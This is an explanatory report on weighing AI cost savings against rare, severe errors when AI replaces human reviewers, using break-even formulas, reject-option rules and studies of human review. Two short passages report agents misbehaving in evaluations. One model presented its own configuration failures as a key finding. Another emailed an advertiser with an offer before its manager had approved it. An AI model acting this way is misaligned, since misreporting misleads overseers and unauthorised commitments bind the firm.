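# Pricing rare but severe errors when AI replaces human reviewers

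## Steady savings and rare large losses: what a firm has to compare

Many jobs consist mainly of deciding cases. A loan officer approves or rejects applications, a claims handler decides whether an insurer pays, a radiologist reads scans, and a factory inspector passes or fails parts. AI systems can now do much of this work for a fraction of what a person costs. Most of them are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read a file and write an answer.

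A firm that replaces human reviewers with AI can easily estimate its saving. The switch also changes its chances of a severe error, such as approving a fraudulent loan, missing a tumour, or passing a cracked part that ends up in an aircraft. Such errors are rare under human reviewers and may well be rare under AI too, so the difference between the two error rates is hard to detect and even harder to price. Insurers and safety engineers have long dealt with losses like these, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

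### The terms

A *judgment role* is a job that produces decisions about individual cases, such as approving, rejecting, inspecting or diagnosing. A pharmacist who checks a prescription before it is dispensed has a judgment role, while a courier who delivers the medicine does not.

A *severe error* is a wrong decision whose cost is many times the cost of making the decision. A pharmacist who misses a tenfold overdose during a two-minute check has made a severe error. Giving a customer the wrong brand of cough syrup isn't severe, because the shop can swap the bottle.

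A business case can easily leave out rare, severe errors. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for building company systems out of AI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), contains a business case that starts from €1,689,038 a year in avoided human work. It subtracts 20% for supervising the agents, then assumes that 3% of the automated acts are wrong and that each wrong one costs twice the human handling it replaced. Errors come to €101,342, or 6% of the gross saving. Since the most expensive handling in the calculation costs €1,500, no single error can cost more than €3,000. That limit may be about right for a lot of office work, but it is far too low for an error such as a tenfold overdose.

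*Frequency* is how often severe errors cause a loss, and *severity* is how large the loss is when they do. House fires, for example, have low frequency and high severity. One can change without the other, which matters when a vendor sells an AI system on its accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) reports an experiment with AI buyers in a simulated market of two sellers. Buyers accepted a deal worse than no deal in 3.56% of decisions in a condition where they had a calculator, and in 24.81% in a condition that relied on disclosure, a sevenfold difference. The loss that only one decision in a hundred exceeded differed far less, at 126 with the calculator and 138 with disclosure, or about 9%.

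*Expected loss* is frequency multiplied by average severity, usually per decision or per year. A phone with a one-in-fifty chance of breaking this year and a replacement price of $500 carries an expected loss of $10 a year. The same multiplication works for automated decisions. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) has a worked example about a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month:

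- Something goes wrong in 3% of decisions, because of bad data, a badly specified model or an unusual case.
- With almost no human oversight, 85% of those failures go through and do harm.
- The average harm costs $50,000 in fines, legal costs and damaged reputation.

Multiplying the three gives $1,275 per application, or $1.275m a month. If people review every approval above $10,000 and, as the example assumes, only 15% of failures get through, the expected loss falls to $225 per application. These illustrative numbers describe a lender with 25.5 harmful incidents a month under full automation. A manager there would learn the expected loss from experience within a quarter, but a firm that suffers one severe error every few years would need decades to learn it.

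The *tail* is the set of rare, very large outcomes at the far end of a distribution of losses. A commute might take thirty to forty minutes on most days, but six hours on the one day in ten years when a bridge closes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 31 public events to check the size of its assumed losses, including the theft of payment-card data from the retailer Target in 2013 ($292m), the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax ($575m) and the 2024 cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare ($2.30bn, by the company's own projection). None of these was an AI failure, and a firm can't use them to estimate how often such losses occur, but they illustrate what a tail looks like. The third loss is more than two and a half times the other two combined, so anyone who had seen only Target and Equifax would have guessed badly at how large a later loss could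 be.

The *human baseline* is the rate and cost of severe errors under the human reviewers whom the AI would replace. Tired pharmacists miss overdoses, for example, and loan officers approve fraudulent loans. A firm should compare the AI with this baseline rather than with perfection, just as a passenger should compare a driverless taxi's accident record with an ordinary taxi's. If the reviewers already let one disaster through every ten years, the firm should count only losses beyond that as a cost of automation. If the AI makes fewer severe errors than the reviewers did, at the same cost per error, automation saves money on both reviewing and errors. The decision is harder when the AI is much cheaper to run but its severe errors cost the firm slightly more in total.

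### Why the saving is easier to see than the loss

The saving from replacing human reviewers is close to certain. It starts the month the reviewers leave and appears in one department's budget, often the one run by the manager who made the decision.

The loss may never come. If it does, it comes late, since a bad loan can take a year or two to default and a missed tumour can take longer to be discovered. By then the manager who automated the work may have another job. Much of the loss also falls outside the department that saved the salaries. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to automate a task and when to leave it to a person, counts financial liability, regulatory penalties and reputational damage among the costs of an automated error. Fines and settlements may come out of the legal budget, lost customers show up in the sales figures, and the customer or patient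 bears whatever the firm does not have to pay for.

The saving is not quite certain. The business case in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* includes a number between 0 and 1 for the share of the net saving that a firm can turn into cash within the year. If the reviewers move to other work in the same firm, their time is free but the payroll has not changed. Still, the firm largely controls this share, and at the end of the year it can look up how much it saved, though not how close it came to a disaster.

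### How well current models do professional work

The potential savings are already large. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot for the tasks that make up every US occupation. They estimated that it could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. That figure is probably too low now, because the models they benchmarked, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current ones. But saving a worker time falls short of replacing the worker, as Wan and colleagues point out.

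Tests that hold a model to the standard of an employee give better evidence of whether it can replace one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs such a test using its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November 2026 round met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. A firm that picks a model by its general score could therefore find that the model does worse than expected on the firm's own cases.

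In the October round, six models each got 11 realistic tasks, about as much context as a new hire would have, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

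In one mistake relevant to judgment roles, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A hurried reader might well have believed it. By contrast, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

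Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds that it does much worse than people at parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. It is presumably also harder to write a checklist for them.

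*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of judgment roles. Its 100 tasks, across 60 occupations, give AI agents a working day in a simulated organisation. The technical work is deliberately easy, and the hard part is knowing what the agent may decide, promise or share. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who must rearrange a schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra handled everything correctly on one of three attempts. On the other two, it emailed an advertiser to offer a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. Such an email costs the firm almost nothing to write, but the firm cannot take it back.

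GPT-6.2 Astra was the best agent overall. It solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% all three times. A firm that lets an AI approve things gets one run per case, so the 84.0% is of little use to it. Averaged over models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness towards colleagues.

Barres and colleagues also include a human baseline, which most such tests lack. Professionals did some of the same workdays, with and without an AI assistant, and faced the same checks on 27 tasks. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 1 point on discretion and fairness, a lead too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison favors the agents, since the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real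 time. Even so, it is a useful reminder that the alternative to a fallible AI is a fallible person. Professionals who worked alone got everything right on only 6.2% of their workdays.

These tests measure ordinary quality, and none comes close to measuring an error that happens once in millions of decisions. *CoworkerBench* has 6,000 runs in total, so a fault that occurs once in 4 million would almost certainly not have appeared in any of them.

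### An invented firm

Suppose a firm makes 1,000,000 approvals a year and is thinking of handing this work to an AI system. The firm and all its numbers are invented.

| | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per approval | $5 | $0.50 |
| Cost per year | $5m | $0.5m |
| Severe errors | 1 in 10 million decisions | 1 in 4 million decisions |
| Severe errors per year | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Cost to the firm of each severe error | $20m | $20m |

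Replacing the human reviewers with the AI system saves $4.5m a year but raises the average frequency of severe errors from one every ten years (0.1 a year) to one every four (0.25 a year). The replacement adds only 0.15 severe errors a year, because the human reviewers would have made the other 0.1.

The two costs per approval are at least believable. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calculates the cost of human review by multiplying time by labour cost and an overhead factor. At $60 an hour including overhead, $5 pays for five minutes. For the AI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, where a token is a word or part of one. Fifty cents then covers 25,000 tokens of reading and 7,500 of writing, roughly a forty-page file and a long, reasoned answer. That leaves nothing for installing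 or monitoring the system.

The error rates have no such support, and they are simpler than real ones would be because both stay the same from year to year. *Operating Imperfect AI* allows for a system that drifts, so that a case with the same risk score becomes more dangerous over time. Every severe error also costs $20m, whether a machine or a person makes it, although a machine's worst mistakes could easily be larger or smaller.

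At these rates, the firm would have no severe errors in about 90% of years under human review and about 78% under AI. Since a year without one is likely at either rate, a quiet first year after the switch would not prove that the AI is as safe as the human reviewers were.

The firm has three options. Under full replacement, the AI system decides all one million cases without human review. With human review of some cases, the AI still reads every case and people check a selection at $5 each, perhaps those with the largest sums or those where the system's confidence is lowest. The lender's $10,000 threshold is one such rule. Human review of all cases can mean keeping the current human process, at $5 a case, or having a person check the AI on every approval, at $5.50. The second arrangement gives up the whole saving and costs another half a million dollars a year, so it makes sense only if the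 AI and the person together avoid severe errors that the person alone would have made.

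## Expected loss per decision and the break-even point

Under full replacement, the invented firm saves $4.50 on every approval. The chance of a severe error on each approval rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 4 million, an increase of 0.15 in a million. At $20m per severe error, that adds $3.00 to the expected loss per approval. The firm therefore has an expected net gain of $1.50 per approval, or $1.5m a year.

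| Per year | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $5.0m | $0.5m |
| Expected loss from severe errors | $2.0m | $5.0m |
| Total | $7.0m | $5.5m |

The rule behind this arithmetic is short. On average, automating a decision pays if

saving per decision > rise in the probability of a severe error × average severity

Dividing the saving by the rise in probability gives the break-even severity, the cost per severe error at which the firm gains nothing from automating. Here it is $4.50 ÷ 0.00000015, or $30m. If the firm trusts its error rates but doesn't know whether a severe error would cost $10m or $25m, it can still automate, because both figures are below $30m.

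By the same rule, if a severe error costs $20m, the AI breaks even when it makes one in every 3.1 million decisions. For this firm, that means one severe error about every three years instead of every four, and few firms could tell those two rates apart.

The $30m figure also applies only if human and AI errors cost the same. If a human error still costs $20m, automation stops saving money once the average AI error costs more than $26m.

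*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, does the same division in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra mistakes per hundred tasks breaks even when each mistake takes 600 minutes to sort out. Health economists use the same ratio to judge whether a treatment is worth its price.

The $1.5m is an average. With the AI system, the firm spends $0.5m in a year without a severe error and $20.5m in a year with one. A firm that could not cover the $20m loss needs to consider that risk as well as the average.

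### Failures that get through

The severe-error rate in the example combines how often the AI gets a case badly wrong with how often nobody stops the wrong decision in time. Srivastava and Sah separate the two in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, the source of the earlier example about a lender. Their formula is

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

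P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a case. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure does harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs.

The hypothetical firm's rate of 1 in 4 million could come from an AI that fails once in 4 million approvals without any checks, or from one that fails once in 400,000 approvals with controls that stop 90% of failures. The expected loss is the same, but the firm with the weaker AI would have ten times as many severe errors if it dropped its controls.

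The proof assumes that harm occurs only when a failure goes through, so correct decisions cause no loss, and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails. The probability of harm is then P(F) times P(H | F, A), and multiplying this by the average severity of harm gives the expected loss.

Srivastava and Sah also show that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that the firm carries out a failed output, provided that every such output does harm. This makes the term easier to measure before any disaster has happened, because the firm can time how long its staff need to switch the system off.

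To find the best level of automation, Srivastava and Sah add up three costs per decision: running the system, paying people to oversee it, and the expected loss. More automation lowers the first two costs and raises the expected loss. Total cost is lowest where

dC_auto/dA + dC_oversight/dA + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

The firm should increase automation until a little more would add as much expected loss as it saves in running and oversight costs. This rule finds the cheapest level if each further step saves no more than the step before and adds at least as much expected loss. If removing the last human check saves the most money, for instance, the rule can give the wrong level, and the firm has to compare its options one by one.

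In the lender example, oversight costs $100,000 a month, or $100 per application, and cuts the expected loss by $1,050 per application, so it would still save money on average at ten times the price.

The assumption that automation leaves the failure rate unchanged suits a firm that already has an AI system and is deciding how closely to supervise it. A firm that is replacing people with AI needs a separate failure rate for each, as in the invented example, because people and AI fail at different rates. According to Srivastava and Sah, the assumption might also fail if a firm tests a fully automated system harder, or if the system handles more cases and therefore more unusual ones.

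Srivastava and Sah also argue that firms spend too much on better models and too little on controls, especially where automation is high. Their formula doesn't establish this. Its terms multiply, so halving the failure rate cuts the expected loss as much as halving the share of failures that get past the controls. Controls are the better purchase only if they achieve the same cut for less money, and the paper has no data on that.

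### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose trading software lost $440m in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software was an automated order router rather than AI, but it made decisions faster than anyone could check them.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new code for sending customers' orders to the exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that activated the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders that it had already filled. It made 4 million trades in 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders.

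To fit this into the formula, Srivastava and Sah put Knight's level of automation at 0.9 and use the same number as the probability that a failure does harm. They assume that Knight could have lost at most $500m. Then $440m = P(F) × 0.9 × $500m, so P(F) is about 0.98. They take this to mean that a failure was nearly certain each time Knight installed software.

The 0.98 is not a forecast, because the formula requires the average loss over all installations, most of which presumably cost Knight nothing, and $440m is the loss from the one that went wrong. Using the loss from a known disaster as the average will produce a high probability. The $500m maximum is also a guess, and a maximum of $1bn would have given 0.49. The SEC put the loss at more than $460m, which gives at least 1.02, an impossible probability. A forecast would have required knowing how many installations Knight had done in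 the past and how many had gone wrong.

Srivastava and Sah use the same inputs for two estimates of what Knight could have avoided. They assume that only 15% of failures would have done harm with closer human oversight, which gives an expected loss of $74m. For better testing, they assume a failure probability of 0.1, which gives $45m. Both figures also depend on the assumed maximum.

The oversight estimate also shows a gap in the formula, which treats severity as fixed even though it depends on how quickly people can step in. The estimate includes a switch that halts trading within five minutes, which Srivastava and Sah represent as a lower chance of a $500m loss. But a halt after five minutes would have reduced the loss, not prevented it. If the loss built up evenly, at about $10m a minute, five minutes would have cost about $51m. Srivastava and Sah list the link between severity and automation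 among their open questions.

While trying to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to send faulty orders too.

The case is better evidence for the value of cheap checks. The SEC found that having someone double-check the installation could have averted the loss. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages.

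Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5m by trading on test data. Knight fixed that particular fault. If it had used that loss to estimate the severity of the next one, the estimate would have been about 60 times too low.

### The price of one error

Severity is easier to estimate where other people have already made the same mistakes and paid for them. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid a single wrong answer. They estimate it for medical diagnosis from four numbers:

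| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout in a malpractice suit | $500,000 | Rounded from $485,348 |
| Share of suits that follow a real error | 2/3 | Published research on claims |
| Chance that a diagnosis leads to a suit | 1 in 100,000 | A doctor faces a claim about every 13.5 years and makes three diagnoses an hour |
| Chance that a diagnosis is wrong | 1 in 100 | Each year 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error, and some adults get several diagnoses |

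The calculation runs as follows:

- One diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit, and two thirds of suits follow a real error. So one diagnosis in 150,000 is both wrong and followed by a suit.
- One diagnosis in 100 is wrong. So one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a suit.
- Dividing $500,000 by 1,500 gives about $333 per wrong diagnosis.

Zellinger and Thomson also put the same estimate at "about $1,000", which their inputs do not produce.

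The $333 covers only malpractice payouts. It leaves out harm to patients who never sue, such as someone whose cancer spreads because of a wrong diagnosis, so the calculation assigns no loss to 1,499 of every 1,500 wrong diagnoses. The figure may also overstate payouts, because it multiplies the chance of facing a claim by the average payout. If some claims end without payment and the average leaves them out, doctors pay less than $333 per error.

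By this measure, an AI that got one more diagnosis wrong in every hundred would add only $3.33 to the cost of each diagnosis. A hospital that saved $4 per diagnosis by using it would still save money overall, but that result reflects malpractice law more than whether the hospital should use the AI. The $3.33 figure is also an average over all wrong diagnoses, from a misnamed rash to a missed tumour, so it is a poor guide to the price of a severe error.

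Zellinger and Thomson mainly use the price of error to choose between AI models. On hard mathematics problems, they compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost more to run. The reasoning models were worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than one cent, assuming waiting cost nothing. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. The same reasoning supports paying for better models in judgment roles. If the invented firm paid $1.00 per approval, instead of $0.50, for a model that makes a severe error once in 5 million decisions, the extra 50 cents would cut the expected loss by $1.00.

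A measure that leaves out the cost of errors can mislead a firm when those errors can't be undone. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, so an attempt that costs $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time costs about $0.63 per correct answer. This works for a mathematics problem if someone can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but a lender can't retry a decision after paying out a fraudulent loan.

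### What checking costs

A person can check the AI's work to avoid paying for errors, but checking can use up most of the saving. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, compares AI with experts on tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

These 2025 figures show how quickly a saving can shrink. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its version for about $0.76, which made it 474 times cheaper than the expert. Reviewers preferred its version to the expert's on 39% of tasks. If the expert reviews every version and redoes the other 61%, the average cost is

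$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The saving falls from $360 per task to $54, so the AI is only 1.18 times cheaper. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the AI is 1.63 times cheaper. With the older GPT-4o, which won on 12.5% of tasks, a single try followed by review and repair cost more than not using AI.

Current models would win more often, but a better model's work still needs review. Lijo calculates that review and waiting time alone would limit GPT-5 to 3.6 times the expert's speed, even if every version were perfect. However, Patwardhan and colleagues think their method is somewhat hard on the AI, because reviewers get faster with practice. They also leave out the time firms spend reviewing human work.

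The tasks in GDPval take hours to do, and reviewing one takes about a quarter as long as doing it. Reviewing an approval saves less time, because a person has to read the same file again to check it properly. The hypothetical firm therefore pays $5 for a review, the same as for a human decision.

Skipping the review makes the AI appear to save much more time. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Skipping the check saves time overall only if correcting the two figures later takes less than 28 minutes.

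Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their calculation, but give enough information to estimate a rough break-even point. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These failures occurred in at most about 1.8% of all tasks. If a firm saved the full $360 per task by skipping review, and its experts would never have made these mistakes, it would break even when each catastrophic mistake cost about $20,000, before counting results that were merely bad.

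### Which cases to send to a person

A firm can keep more of the saving by having people check only some cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of AI systems that can decline to answer, traces the idea back to at least 1970. The standard rule is named after Chow, one of the researchers who studied the problem that year.

The rule compares two costs. Let q be the probability that the AI is right about a case, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of human review. If the AI decides, the expected cost is (1 − q) × L. If a person who makes no mistakes decides, the cost is c. The firm should therefore send the case to a person if

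(1 − q) × L > c, or equally q < 1 − c/L

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no threshold has a lower expected cost than the break-even threshold if the AI's probabilities are accurate. If a review costs $5 and a mistake would cost $50, the firm should send the case to a person when the AI is less than 90% likely to be right. If a mistake would cost $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A firm that uses one threshold for every case therefore wastes money reviewing small cases and takes too much risk on large ones.

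For the invented firm, $5 divided by $20m is 1 in 4 million, which equals the AI's average rate of severe errors. If human reviewers caught every error, the firm would break even on reviewing an average case and should review every riskier one.

People also make mistakes, so the rule needs another term. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the probability r that an error remains after review. Review then pays if

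c + r × L < (1 − q) × L

If the firm's reviewers still make a severe error once in 10 million cases, each review costs $7, made up of $5 for the review itself and $2 in expected loss. A case is worth sending to a reviewer only if its risk is above about 1 in 2.9 million, and the average case falls below that threshold.

Selective review works best when a small share of cases carries most of the risk. Suppose that 10% of the invented firm's cases account for 80% of the AI's severe errors, and that the firm can identify those cases. Each of these 100,000 cases carries an expected loss of $40, so a $7 review is cheap. Reviewing them costs $0.5m a year and cuts the expected loss from $5m to $1.2m. The firm's total cost is then $2.2m, compared with $5.5m under full replacement and $7m with human reviewers. If reviewers caught only half of the AI's severe errors in those cases, the total would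 be $4m.

Identifying the risky cases is the weak point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve an application, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. On average, they were right 75% to 80% of the time, while their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are weaker than the best current ones.

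DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to work out the expected cost of acting before deciding whether to pass a case on. When the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the model followed this rule almost perfectly. Without that number, it made up its own estimates and followed the rule about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but the model still needs a source for the probability, and this is probably true of better models too.

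For severe errors, the estimated probability of being right also has to be extremely precise. The invented firm's threshold is 99.999975%, so an estimate that is off by one percentage point is useless. Even for ordinary errors, Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are very inaccurate, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes in its review of earlier work.

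A firm with a fixed number of reviewers needs only to rank its cases, without knowing the probability of error in each. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the cheapest policy is to send people the cases where review is expected to save the most, after subtracting the costs of review and reviewers' mistakes. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before. The ranking still has to identify the dangerous cases correctly. If the AI confidently approves a forged document, that case could end up at the bottom of the list.

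Reviewers' time may also be worth more than their wages. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts, time spent on one case delays the other cases. A busy firm should add the cost of that delay to c and send fewer cases to review.

In Lijo's model, the reviewer keeps checking a draft until the chance of a remaining mistake is too small to justify more time. If finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours, the reviewer stops when that chance is about 0.85%. This is true whether the draft started with a 10% or a 2% chance of a mistake. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the mistakes that get through, until the starting chance falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time.

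All of this assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is told the wrong rate, using an AI reviewer to check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer received the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the stated rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs.

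## What a human reviewer catches when errors are rare

Reviewers are worth paying for only if they catch errors, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Adjusting Chow's rule for reviewers' mistakes requires an estimate of the share of errors they miss. A firm that measures this with a test full of errors will probably get an estimate that is too low.

### Rare targets

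In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

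Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. For those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Many misses were therefore slips by people who had seen the tool but answered "no" out of habit. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same thing would happen to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

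Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal clinical work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

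The two settings differed in more than how often cancer appeared, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that one would expect people to try harder with apparently real patients, which would have lowered the miss rate in the clinic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. A firm might therefore catch more errors by telling reviewers to stop cases on weaker evidence, although they would also stop more good cases.

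The laboratory figures may be too high for most judgment roles. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and a loan officer rarely gets such quick feedback. Effects were also larger in small studies than in big ones, perhaps because some small studies with weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues note that rarity without feedback can have the opposite effect when people sort items one at a time instead of searching for a target. They start to count harmless items as members of the rare category. Reading a loan file probably involves both searching and sorting.

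Few experiments have tested targets rarer than one in a hundred, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one that used data from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may be because players didn't know what the rarest items looked like. Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks players adjusted to how often each item appeared and stopped looking for the rarest. If so, finding plenty of ordinary mistakes won't keep a reviewer alert to a severe one. The invented firm's severe errors, at 1 in 4 million, are thousands of times rarer than anything in the game.

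One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced the effect in a letter-search task, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the one people later had to find. A lender that plants forged payslips may therefore do little to help its reviewers notice forged passports, though it would at least learn how often they miss forged payslips.

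### Checking an answer the AI has already given

A reviewer who checks an AI's decision usually sees the decision first. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to overlook problems the aid doesn't flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research in which experts were also prone to this bias, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

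Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a recent experiment in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians even though they had been trained in how AI works and where it fails. In experiments on reading medical images, people's accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez treats these results as only suggestive because they come from small studies or designs that can't isolate the cause.

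People can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so adding a physician made the result worse. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

A firm can therefore learn almost nothing about a reviewer's usefulness from their overall accuracy. At the invented firm, a reviewer who always agreed with the AI would approve a severe error in only one of every 4 million cases, but would never catch one. The firm has to test reviewers on cases that the AI got wrong, showing them the AI's answer if they normally see it. It could also have them decide before they see the answer, which should reduce the bias but takes as long as an ordinary human decision.

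### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on replacing some human review comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

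About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262 (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026), with about the same share of false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure this.

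The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers. They correspond to the severe errors in this report's example, because the reviewer passed the case and the harm appeared later. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to breast screening, notes that doctors have traditionally counted them as false negatives.

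Readers could have spotted only 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, according to estimates reported by ecancer. The rest were invisible then or grew afterwards. These cancers occur in both groups, so they make a difference between the two ways of reading harder to see.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard double reading group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The 12% reduction could be chance, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was meant to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

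Screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers in its group, and standard reading found 73.8%. The difference is statistically significant, but it partly depends on the extra cancers found at screening, some of which may be harmless.

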